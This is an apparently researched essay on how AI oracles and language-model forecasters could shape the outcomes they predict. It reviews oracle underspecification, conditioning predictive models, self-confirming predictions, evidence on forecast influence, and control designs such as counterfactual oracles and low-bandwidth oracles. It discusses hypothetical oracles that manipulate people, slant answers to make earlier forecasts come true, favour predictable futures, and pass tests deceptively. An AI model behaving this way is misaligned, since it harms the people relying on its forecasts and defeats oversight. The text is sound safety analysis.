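The new model's forecasts can't change text that already exists. If an event in the corpus has probability q given its context, then f(p) = q for every forecast p. A model that ignores its influence predicts q. A model that looks for a fixed point solves p = f(p), which also gives q. A model that minimises expected log-loss minimises H(q) + D(q‖p), and since it can't change H(q), it predicts q too. All three therefore have the same loss on every passage, and more historical text would not distinguish them.

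Training on the corpus rules out indiscriminately exaggerating probabilities to influence events, because exaggerating the probability of a past event only raises the loss. To shape outcomes without losing accuracy in training, a model would have to distinguish questions it can influence from questions it can't.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein, 2023) calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores how its prediction affects the world, and "consequence-aware" if it takes this effect into account. In the table, only the model that forecasts 60% is consequence-blind.

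They also describe policies that look beyond the current question. One would minimise total inaccuracy over all the questions the oracle will ever receive. Log-loss is never negative, so such an oracle could lower its total by discouraging people from asking more questions. Another would try to make its earlier forecasts come true. After forecasting on Monday that the share price would rise, it might slant an answer about the same company on Tuesday. These policies can also match an honest forecaster's loss on historical data.

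### The argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*

Hubinger and colleagues consider a language model that infers what kind of world would produce the text in its prompt, then predicts what text would come next in that world. The future it predicts will probably contain people who consult predictive models, possibly including this one, so a good prediction has to account for what those models will output and how people will react.

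Training on a corpus doesn't teach a model what to predict when people will act on its forecasts. The model's predictions never influenced the corpus, so allowing for such influence never lowered its loss. Training also never penalised allowing for influence where it would have made sense, because the corpus contained no such cases. But the corpus does contain many examples of people reasoning about how forecasts, including their own, will change events. A model could learn this reasoning and apply it to its own output.

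Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained on old market data and news, whose users buy and sell shares on its advice. If the model accounts for its effect on the market, it may predict a fall in prices that comes true because the prediction causes a sell-off. It might instead limit how far it follows this feedback, by assuming some typical forecast or considering only a few rounds of reactions. They consider that less dangerous, but nobody knows what assumption the model would start from.

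The danger they stress most is that a model might choose among possible futures by how predictable they are. Very predictable futures are not generally good, because "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". They think it plausible, but do not assume, that models will generally try to maximise accuracy, and they warn that even this harmless-sounding goal could be unsafe.

People might refuse to act on a forecast that would lead to a terrible outcome, which would prevent it from fulfilling itself. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a forecast would then only have to describe a future that looks good to its readers, and people judge distant, unfamiliar futures poorly. Some bad forecasts would also still fulfill themselves because acting on them is in each person's individual interest. Every shareholder may prefer a rising price, but one who hears that the price will fall is still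 better off selling.

Hudson and colleagues are somewhat less worried about this. A forecast has to look good enough for people to go along with it, but making it look better than that may not make it more likely to come true. The model would then have no reason to keep making the forecast look better at the expense of the actual outcome.

A model would also need to predict how readers will respond, which is often unclear even to specialists. Levmore (2026) observes in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that it is often hard to know whether a prediction is more likely to negate or fulfil itself. If the model misjudges the response in the share example and publishes 90% when investors don't react, its expected loss is 0.984, much worse than the 0.673 for an honest forecast of 60%. Outcome-shaping is therefore most plausible where a model has good evidence about its readers, or where almost any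 reader would react the same way.

### The reply that the loss concerns only the next token

A natural objection is that a language model doesn't forecast share prices at all. As with the weather columnists, its loss rewards it for writing the number an analyst would write, regardless of how investors would react. On this view, none of the three rows in the table would describe it.

This correctly describes what the loss measures, and it weakens the case for treating the model as pursuing accurate forecasts. A network could continue text very well without calculating how readers will respond to its output.

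But a user can also ask for next year's news report on the share price. As with the report on Tuesday's rain, the model then has to predict the event itself. If investors see its answer first, the real report will depend on that answer. The corpus contains no report that depended on the new model's output, so the token loss doesn't determine how the model handles this one. The objection shows that corpus training doesn't reward influence. Hubinger and colleagues accept this, but they are concerned about how the model generalises to cases that training never covered.

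### Is honest reporting the simpler rule?

If the policies get the same loss in training, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Hudson and colleagues suggest that training may favour honesty because it is simpler. An honest forecaster only has to estimate the probabilities and report them, while a score-maximiser also has to calculate which report would score best. On historical text this extra calculation never improves the score, so a simpler model could leave it out.

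They illustrate the difference with two fixed points, one giving outcome A a probability of 80% and the other 30%. A score-maximiser would choose 80% because it makes the outcome more predictable. An honest reporter has no reason to prefer either and would need some other way to choose.

The argument from simplicity counts against score-maximising, but it doesn't show that the model would ignore its influence. A model that honestly reports its beliefs might still include the effect of its own forecast in a detailed picture of the world. Hudson and colleagues think that an oracle that ignores all its effects is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make it more likely. They are more hopeful that training will produce an oracle that treats each question separately, but they can't guarantee or test for that either.

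Simplicity is also hard to judge from outside the network. If a model already used a general procedure for choosing high-scoring answers on many other tasks, applying it to forecasts might add little complexity.

### *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (LessWrong, October 2019), characters argue about whether a powerful prediction machine will make self-fulfilling prophecies. An intern points out that several different predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine would need some way to choose between them. A mathematician answers that training only moves the machine's outputs towards what happened, so the predictions might never reach a fixed point and could cycle instead. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events that others think unlikely.

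Demski meant the ending partly to suggest that none of the characters had got it right. The mathematician and the economist describe a machine that keeps learning from the results of its predictions, so their arguments apply only weakly to a model trained only on a fixed corpus. The intern's point applies to such a model, provided the model takes its own influence into account.

Some readers doubted that the model would seek self-fulfilling predictions. A learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data, and ordinary training doesn't identify any forecaster in the model's picture of the world as the model itself. Seeking such predictions also seems to need an extra step. A stock analyst about to call a share overvalued might realise that her column will make investors sell until the share is no longer overvalued. She could then look for a fixed point, meaning a claim that would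 stay true after publication. A prediction program has no reputation to protect and wouldn't make this check unless something in its design or training caused it to.

That objection is a good one against deliberate self-fulfilment, but a model can reach a fixed point without recognising itself. Suppose it predicts the future by revising a draft until its parts are consistent, and the draft includes a famous AI forecaster whose predictions usually come true. If that forecaster's prediction is 60% and investors' reactions make the true figure 65%, the draft is inconsistent. Changing the prediction to 65% makes the true figure 67.5%, and further revisions converge on 70%. Hudson and colleagues make a similar point about an oracle that models the system it runs on but doesn't connect that system with itself.

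Repeated use can have the same effect. Suppose the model never accounts for the influence of its current forecast, but its prompt includes the forecast the site published yesterday. On the first day it forecasts 60%. On the second day it accounts for investors' reaction to the 60% and forecasts 65%. Its next forecasts are 67.5%, then about 69%, and so on towards 70%, even though nobody has retrained it or rewarded it for self-consistency.

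In both cases the model reaches a fixed point without comparing the losses of different forecasts. Fixed points are therefore easier to reach than the 90% forecast, which requires the model to give up accuracy for predictability.

### How far a self-consistent forecast can move the outcome

Stuart Armstrong argues that fixed points can be dangerous even if nothing selects them for predictability. In *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad*, he imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks it to predict the final amount. Whatever the charity predicts, the donor will give £1 less, down to a minimum of zero, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead gave £1 more than predicted, up to £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction would be £2,000,000.

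The argument assumes that people respond to the announced prediction and that there is a fixed point, meaning a prediction that is accurate once people have responded to it. A fixed point must exist if the response is continuous and the possible outcomes lie within a closed range. (If the generous donor gave nothing to anyone who predicted more than £1,999,999, no prediction would be accurate.) The crucial premise is that the position of the fixed point depends entirely on how people respond to predictions. The original cheque could have been for any amount, and the accurate prediction would still have been £0. A forecaster that makes only self-consistent predictions can therefore lead to an outcome very far from what would have happened without it.

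"Arbitrarily bad" is a slight overstatement, because the result could equally be arbitrarily good, as with the generous donor. The argument shows that accuracy does not protect against bad outcomes, but we would need a further reason to expect them, such as bad futures being predictable.

The donor also tracks the prediction pound for pound, so the influence slope is 1. Suppose instead that the donation moves by only a fraction s of any change in the prediction, and that predicting £1,000,000 still produces £1 less. The fixed point is then below £1,000,000 by

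£1/(1 − s).

With s = 0.5, the charity loses £2, and with s = 0.99 it loses £100. It loses the whole £1 million only when s reaches 0.999999. Small distortions in people's responses can produce an extreme fixed point only if outcomes follow predictions almost exactly over a wide range.

A forecaster that ignored its influence would do well here. It would predict £1,000,000, the donor would give £999,999, and the prediction would be wrong by £1. If the forecaster instead insisted on perfect accuracy, the charity would receive almost nothing.

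Armstrong agrees that real donors don't behave like this, and that where predictions do fulfil themselves, as in politics, the situation was often already finely balanced. He is more worried about forecasts that suggest something new to do. For example, the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit, and the AI predicts zero. The owner assumes the forecast reflects a coming disaster and closes the company. If the AI had predicted $10 million, the owner might have cancelled every project except one huge gamble that could conceivably earn that much.

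The zero forecast is easy to fulfil because the owner can close the company. The forecast of ten million is much harder to fulfil, since believing it doesn't make the gamble succeed. It is self-consistent only if the company would earn that much on average after the owner reorganised it. Before closing the company, an owner could also ask why the AI forecast zero profit, or consult another forecaster.

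A commenter objected that a simple predictor couldn't discover such strategies, because the past data contain no examples of them. Armstrong accepts that this is a practical barrier for many designs, but he fears that an AI could learn them gradually, starting with ordinary forecasts that change behaviour a little. His worry is reasonable for live training, where the forecaster learns from reactions to its own forecasts. A model trained only on a fixed corpus doesn't get that feedback, so it would have to work out the strategy from its general knowledge of people.

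### Questions the answer cannot affect

Users can avoid part of the problem by asking about the past, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest. If a model's training text ends in June and developers finish the model in December, users can ask for September's share price. The model hasn't seen that price, but its forecast can't change it, so all three ways of treating influence again give the same prediction.

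This approach works only if the model's estimate of the current date is accurate enough. A model that estimated the date as August might treat September as something it could still influence. The approach also rules out most of the questions people want a forecaster to answer.

Users could instead describe a future in which everyone ignores the model's answer. But people rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so the description suggests that something unusual has happened, and the model may predict the consequences of that. Other AI systems might also anticipate the hidden answer and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this approach and see more hope in describing a world with no powerful AI systems.

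### A test for outcome-shaping

Hubinger and colleagues propose a test of whether a model favours predictable outcomes. The tester tells the model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asks about something complicated they will do later, such as which experiment they will run next and what they will find. The tester then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer. If the model describes simpler experiments when it expects people to follow its answer, it may be choosing outcomes that are easier to predict.

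A difference between the two conditions would be hard to interpret. Someone who promises to follow an answer seems to be asking for advice, and a helpful adviser would recommend an experiment that people can carry out. The corpus is full of such advice, so a model that only imitates its authors could be mistaken for one that shapes outcomes. Simple experiments are also more likely to go as planned, so predicting one is sensible once people have promised to follow the answer.

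For all their tests of this kind, Hubinger and colleagues say the model should have had no training on such questions beyond its corpus, since further training could produce whatever answer the developers wanted. Testers should also compare the results with human answers, because a model may behave like an agent only because it imitates people. A good result cannot rule out deception, since a deceptive model could give the expected answers.

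A tester could remove some of the ambiguity by stating the response function. The prompt would give the share-price formula, say that the site will publish the model's forecast, and ask for a probability. An answer near 60% would suggest that the model ignores its influence, one near 70% that it looks for a fixed point, and one near 90% that it minimises expected loss. If the prompt said instead that nobody would see the forecast, a model using any of these approaches should answer 60%. The prompt would have to avoid asking for the best score, or the model might treat the problem as an exercise. Even a clear result would show only what the model does when told how its forecast affects the outcome, and it might behave differently when it has to infer how readers will react.

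It is not known whether models released in 2025 or 2026 favour simpler outcomes when people promise to follow their answers. Testing a commercial chatbot wouldn't show what corpus training does by itself, because developers usually train chatbots further with reinforcement learning. The models that learned to answer wrongly with low confidence had been rewarded for predictable outcomes, so they are evidence about the effects of that reward, not about how a model generalises from a corpus. A cleaner test would compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after reinforcement learning.

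## How much do published forecasts change what happens?

The share-price example assumed an influence slope of 0.5. If real slopes are much smaller, a forecaster scored by log-loss has little reason to distort its forecasts, because the best-scoring forecast is never further from the true probability than 0.224 times the largest slope. Researchers have measured how forecasts affect voters, traders and other forecasters, but few of their results can be converted directly into a slope.

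### Accurate forecasts can hide their own effects

A model's past accuracy is a poor guide to how much its forecasts change what happens. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients. The hospital uses its old records to build a model that predicts six-month survival, and treats only the patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst forecasts, but their tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people who would have benefited.

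Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours. When the hospital treated everyone, 40% of these patients survived six months, compared with 60% of the others. Without radiotherapy, only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive. The forecast and the survival rate for the other patients both stay at 60%.

| Stage | Forecast for fast-growing tumours | Actual survival | AUC | Average log-loss |
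|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 40% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| Model guides treatment | 40% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.632 |
| Model refitted to the new outcomes | 20% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.587 |

AUC, a standard measure in medicine, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Both AUC and log-loss improve because more patients die.

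Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and in their simulations AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 with ordinary treatment effects. They used no patient data, so their results don't show how often this happens in hospitals. Conversely, if doctors give high-risk patients extra treatment and it works, AUC may fall, and a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it.

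A loss of calibration is a partial warning that forecasts are changing outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated in use only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. In the second row of the table, the model forecasts 40% survival, but only 20% of patients survive. However, a new drug or a different mix of patients could also produce such a gap, and refitting the model removes the gap.

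Self-defeating forecasts are easier to notice than self-fulfilling ones. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin discuss a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. If doctors had sent them home because of the low score, more would have died than the model predicted, and the error would have alerted someone. When an employment office withholds training from people with a high risk of long-term unemployment, and they stay unemployed, no error appears. Zezulka and Genin found in Swiss records that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to gain the most from it.

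### Randomising and withholding forecasts

A good model gives different scores to people who would have had different outcomes anyway, so comparing people with high and low scores doesn't measure the effect of the scores. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning yes-or-no predictions at random and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. The groups then differ systematically only in the predictions they received.

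If the outcome has probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, their estimate of the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

The same method can measure an influence slope. Suppose a forecaster publishes 60% for a random half of similar events and 70% for the rest. The slope is the difference in how often the events happen, divided by 0.1. If 70% is a fixed point and the response is linear, the formula gives:

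| Influence slope | Event's probability after "60%" | Event's probability after "70%" | Events needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 70% | 670 |
| 0.25 | 67.5% | 70% | 2,600 |
| 0.01 | 69.9% | 70% | 1.6 million |

These figures are optimistic because the formula puts the average result at the threshold of significance. A test of this size would therefore miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting the effect 80% of the time would take about twice as many events.

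Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for settings where the effect is too small to detect with the cases available. The benefit a forecaster gets from exploiting its influence also shrinks with the square of the slope. If a very large test can't detect the influence, the forecaster can therefore gain little from it on any one forecast.

The simple version of the test can also miss a large effect if a forecast makes an event more likely in some places and less likely in others, because the two effects can cancel in the totals. In medicine, few people would accept giving doctors random estimates of a patient's chance of dying.

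Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers can see the model and then compares their patients' outcomes. This doesn't require anyone to publish a false forecast. It measures the total effect of having the forecasts, but not the slope, which depends on how outcomes differ between one forecast and another. (Developers could also withhold forecasts as part of training, for a different purpose.)

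Gower-Winter and Krempl used real records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed recommended clothes on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Placement had a statistically significant effect in the menswear data (p = 0.014) but not in the womenswear data (p = 0.87). Even the menswear effect was negligible, with a correlation of 0.004, and tests on random samples of 100,000 records detected it only about half the time. A position on a page isn't really a forecast, so the case mainly shows how much data is needed to detect a weak influence.

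### Election forecasts and turnout

The earlier election example assumed that supporters of a likely winner stay at home. An experiment with 1,171 people in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) offers some support for this. In each of five rounds, participants joined a team and saw a randomly chosen probability that it would win. They could pay $1 to vote for the team. If it won, they gained $2, and if it lost, they lost $2. A forecast 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. Forecasts of the teams' vote shares had no detectable effect.

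A fall in turnout can change the winner only if it affects one side more than the other. Suppose a candidate has 51% support and 60% of each side would normally vote. If turnout fell by 3.4 points among her supporters only, she would get 49.5% of the vote and lose. If both sides reacted equally, she would still get 51%. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that people reacted differently when their team was ahead. They argue that the effect could still be one-sided in real elections, partly because the American news outlets that publish win probabilities have mostly left-leaning audiences.

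Andrew Gelman's *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) describes a dispute among researchers over whether the result applies to real voters. Oleg Urminsky reported no significant effect on people's stated intention to vote across four similar studies with 854 participants (p = 0.13). Westwood's team replied that 93% of people in their own survey said they would vote, which left little room for a forecast to have an effect, whereas voting in the game had a cost. Gelman thought Urminsky's data were too noisy to settle the question and remained undecided.

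Field experiments found that polls showing a close race had little or no effect on turnout. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment before the 2010 elections for US state governors, in which some voters saw a poll with a narrow margin and others saw one with a wide margin. The researchers then checked official records to see who voted. The narrow poll changed what people believed. For example, their average estimate of the chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the race rose by 2.5 percentage points. But it didn't make them more likely to vote. In 2014 the researchers mailed similar polls to about 80,000 households, and the results ruled out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points.

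Voters may have thrown the postcards away unread, but that can't explain the 2010 result, because there the researchers measured how beliefs changed. Both experiments used polls, and the voting game suggests that people react more to win probabilities. The experiments also reached individual voters without changing the campaign. A forecast that everyone sees could affect where parties spend money and how much the press covers a race.

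Larger effects appear when the news is public and close to certain. Before a voting reform, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the result. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* reports a fall of 3 to 4 points after Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before voting ended in the presidential run-off. Neither figure is a good estimate of the effect of an ordinary forecast published weeks before an election.

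Even the direction of a forecast's effect is uncertain. Morton and colleagues also found that exit polls increased bandwagon voting, in which people vote for the expected winner. Bandwagon voting makes a forecast of victory more likely to come true, while complacency among the expected winner's supporters makes it less likely.

Forecasts can move markets more easily than elections. On the night of the 2018 US midterms, an error in the live model on the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight raised its estimate of the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives to about 60%. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that US government bond yields briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. The faulty forecast probably influenced these prices, but most people had already voted by then, and the Republicans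 lost the House.

### Do language models' forecasts influence human forecasters?

People who consult different language models may get much the same forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work almost like a single oracle.

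That correlation is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it looks, because every forecaster's error includes the same unpredictable outcome. If every event were a coin toss and two forecasters each independently picked 30% or 70% at random, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86 by this measure. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

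Spiro then tested whether this bias had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between the start of that month and February 2023, the Metaculus crowd moved somewhat towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20). But the models' forecasts also tended to point towards the actual outcome, and the crowd could have moved that way by following the news. After Spiro controlled for this, the crowd had moved 2.3% of the distance towards the models' forecasts, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36; 95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%).

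This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. Spiro collected those forecasts in 2025 from models that nobody could have consulted in early 2023, so the comparison assumes that the chatbot available then would have given similar answers.

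Spiro also compared the models' average bias with the crowd's in five subject areas. The correlation was 0.87 on questions that closed before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 on later questions. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but the 0.87 correlation suggests that the models may have learned human biases from their training text. Similarity between human and AI forecasts is therefore not enough to show that people are copying AI.

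AI systems can also act on forecasts directly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents as increasingly active traders on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. It attributes uniformity among these traders to preference optimization, which trains models on judgements of which answers are better. A small trader has little incentive to distort a market. But if a thousand small accounts run the same model and its developers train it on their combined score, the model has the incentives of one large trader.

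### One reader or a million

A forecast read by one person can have a steep influence slope if that person controls the outcome, as a doctor deciding on treatment may. But one ordinary investor who reads a forecast in a private chat has almost no effect on a large company's share price, so the slope of 0.5 in the share-price example requires many investors to see the forecast and act on it.

If a million investors separately ask a chatbot the same question and get the same answer, the combined effect may be close to that of a published forecast. But changing only one of those answers would make almost no difference. If all the investors had equal influence, a combined slope of 0.5 would give each answer a slope of 0.0000005.

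If developers used reinforcement learning and scored each answer separately, the reward would reflect only that answer's tiny effect on its own score, so training would give the model almost no incentive to shape the outcome. But if a company compared whole models, each serving a different market, each model's average loss would include the combined effect of all its answers.

How researchers can measure a forecast's influence also depends on whether people share the outcome. Gerber and colleagues could randomly assign different polls to different voters because each voter decides separately whether to vote. Investors in one company all face the same share price, so a test of how forecasts affect that price has to randomise between companies. A national election has only one outcome, so no experiment within it can measure whether a different national forecast would have changed the winner.

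None of these studies measures how much a language model's forecasts change the events they predict. A financial site that covers many small companies could measure this by randomly raising or lowering some of its published forecasts, but it would then be publishing figures it believed were wrong. If the forecasts were ten percentage points apart and this changed the probability of the event by 2.5 points (a slope of 0.25), the site would need more than 10,000 companies for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

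## Does scoring an oracle only on answers nobody reads remove the incentive?

Developers can keep a forecast's influence out of its score without having to measure that influence. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a counterfactual oracle, which gets a score only for answers that nobody reads. Each question goes through these steps:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
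2. A random draw, which the answer can't affect, decides whether to hide it.
3. If the draw hides the answer, an automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and computes the score. No person ever sees the answer.
4. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets no score, and people read the answer after its part is over.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding an answer an erasure. They designed the procedure for a worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that would get the highest possible reward by manipulating people into releasing it. If developers switched such an oracle off before anyone read its answers and never scored it, it would have no incentive to manipulate anyone or to be accurate. Occasionally scoring a hidden answer gives it an incentive to be accurate.

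### Why influence on readers can't improve the score

In live forecasting, the incentive to shape outcomes came from the path

parameters → forecast → outcome → loss.

With a counterfactual oracle, the path from forecast to outcome to loss is always broken. If the draw hides the forecast, no arrow runs from forecast to outcome, and if people read it, no arrow runs from outcome to loss. By the earlier test, the oracle can therefore have no control incentive on the outcome. Everitt and colleagues (2019) represent this with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does, and only the second affects the oracle's reward.

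Let h be the share of answers that the draw hides, and let f₀ be the event's probability when nobody reads an answer. The expected log-loss of reporting p is

h × [−f₀ log p − (1 − f₀) log(1 − p)].

The expected score no longer depends on the response function f. Since f₀ is a constant, the usual proof that honest reporting is optimal applies, and the best report is f₀ whatever the hiding rate.

The oracle must be unable to influence the draw that decides whether an answer is published or scored. Log-loss is never negative, and published answers add nothing to it because they aren't scored, so an oracle that could influence the draw would minimize its loss by getting every answer published.

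### A crash that a warning makes more likely

Suppose a stock-market crash has a 10% chance this month if nobody publishes a forecast, and a 40% chance if someone publishes a warning, because the warning makes investors sell. Investors treat any published crash probability above 5% as a warning.

| Oracle's report | Expected log-loss if hidden and scored | Chance of a crash if published |
|---|---|---|
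| 5% | 0.346 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.325 | 40% |
| 40% | 0.551 | 40% |

The oracle reports 10% because that is the chance of a crash when its answer is scored. If the site publishes the figure, the chance rises to 40%, and readers who take 10% as the current risk underestimate it by a factor of four.

The figure is more useful to a regulator who reads it in private, because it is the risk if she says nothing. To decide whether to issue a warning, she would also need the 40%, which is a conditional prediction.

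The oracle's answer is most useful when readers can prevent the event. Suppose a bridge has a 40% chance of collapsing if its engineers hear nothing, and a 1% chance if they get a warning and close it. The oracle reports 40%, which is what the engineers need to know, even though closing the bridge makes the figure wrong. If they close it only when the reported figure is above 5%, no published probability would be accurate, so an oracle restricted to fixed points would have nothing to report. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that negate themselves.

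Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the procedure on 26 fictional companies. A small neural network predicted each company's profit and learned only from hidden predictions. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For example, if a company would have earned 6, the network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The counterfactual prediction is therefore 1.8 too low. The only prediction that would stay accurate after publication is 10.5, but publishing it would raise the profit by 4.5 instead of 1.8.

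### How many answers get a score

If 1 in 100 answers is hidden and scored, an oracle that answers 10,000 questions is scored on about 100 of them, and people can read the rest. If all 100 scored questions were about crashes that each had a 10% chance of happening, about ten crashes would happen. That is enough to estimate the chance only to within about six percentage points.

Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster on 10,000 past questions. If developers hid and scored only one answer in 100, they would need a million answers to live questions to get as many scores. FutureWorld collected 500 questions each evening and would have scored about five of them. Developers could get more scores by hiding half the answers, but readers would then lose half the forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow one erasure to cover several questions, with the scores added together.

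### Erasure markers

The original design trains the oracle with a reward. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version without a reward, after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a simple sequence predictor would be enough. The predictor receives a history of past observations and its own past predictions, with a marker, e, whenever an erasure happens.

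To make a new prediction, the predictor finds the best forecast of the next observation given the history followed by e. It does this even when people are going to read the result. If h is the history, o the next observation and p and p′ any two predictions, the design requires

P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′).

In words, once an erasure has happened, the content of the prediction makes no difference to what comes next.

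Armstrong suggests comparing the predictions with and without the marker to estimate how manipulative a prediction could be. In the crash example, the predictor would give 10% with the marker, while the only self-consistent prediction without it is 40%. Users could tell from this gap that publishing a forecast affects the outcome.

For a language model, the marker could be a line in the prompt such as "Nobody will read this answer." The line is false whenever someone does read the answer, and a capable model might infer this from the rest of the prompt. The model has more reason to rely on the marker if past answers were actually erased when it appeared.

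### Sealed forecasts

Developers could also skip the draw. They could keep the forecasts they plan to train on sealed until the outcomes are known, and never train on the ones they publish. FutureWorld's stored forecasts would count as sealed if nobody acted on them before the next evening. Every sealed forecast gets a score, so this method needs far fewer forecasts than hiding 1 in 100.

The sealed questions may differ from the published ones. If developers seal only questions about sport and weather, the scores show little about how well the model forecasts bank runs. The model may also learn to recognise the sealed questions. Developers can avoid both problems by deciding at random, after each answer, whether to seal and score it. The scored answers are then a fair sample of all the answers, and nothing in a question indicates whether its answer will be scored.

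Developers also shouldn't publish one forecast from a model and score a sealed forecast from the same model on the same question, because the published forecast can change the outcome that determines the sealed one's score. As in group training, a gradient step on the sealed forecast doesn't reward this influence, but choosing between models that serve different markets still could.

### Choosing from a fixed list

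Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its developers consider safe. In the most extreme version, the oracle can say only yes or no. People always read the answer, and the oracle gets a score once the outcome is known.

This limits what the oracle can do, but the oracle still has an incentive to shape outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer with the best expected score is the same as if the oracle had said nothing. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

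Developers can exclude some harmful forecasts from the list of allowed answers. In the bank-run example, they could break the tie between 10% and 90% by allowing only 10% and 60%, which would make 10% the best answer. But they would have to know in advance which forecasts cause runs, and they could no longer use the oracle to detect a bank that really was likely to fail.

Several safe answers can also combine into a dangerous one. Suppose developers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, and want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If the developers can't check either half alone, each oracle could supply half of a manipulative message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the second question only after developers have checked and scored the first answer. For the same reason, each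 oracle's reward must depend only on its current answer.

The low-bandwidth oracle's one advantage over the counterfactual design is that it can answer questions whose outcome depends on people acting on the answer. For example, a funder could ask which research project to support, fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly picked project, and score the oracle on how much better its choice did.

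### Which world does the answer describe?

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that a counterfactual answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, a premise that anyone reading it knows is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer isn't a forecast of what will happen to them.

This is correct, and a serious limitation for a public forecasting site. Armstrong replies that the counterfactual answer is at least easy to interpret, because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction. A self-confirming prediction could lie almost anywhere, and people can't tell where unless they understand the response to it very well. The bridge engineers have no use for a self-confirming prediction, though the investors might prefer one.

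The paper proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single figure. The oracle must report the smallest set that remains correct even if readers narrow it down and act on only part of it. Under certain conditions, the smallest such interval runs from the probability if the oracle gives no answer to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. In the earlier share-price example, that is 60% to 70%. This assumes that the effect of publishing a range is somewhere between the effects of publishing the single figures in it.

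A range can be too wide to help. The paper's example is a startup whose chance of success would match the published forecast if that forecast were 10%, 80% or 90%. The smallest set that includes all three and passes the test runs from 10% to 90%.

### The cost of hiding a warning

Hiding forecasts at random could lead to deaths that the forecasts would have prevented. If 1 in 100 warnings were hidden, engineers would miss about 100 of 10,000 warnings about bridges like the one above. Around 40 of the bridges whose warnings were hidden would collapse, compared with one if the engineers had received the warnings.

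Slow events create a different problem. No one can score a forecast for 2040 until 2040, and someone must keep it hidden until then. Some questions never get a useful score because the event depends on someone acting. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when the draw hides the oracle's answer.

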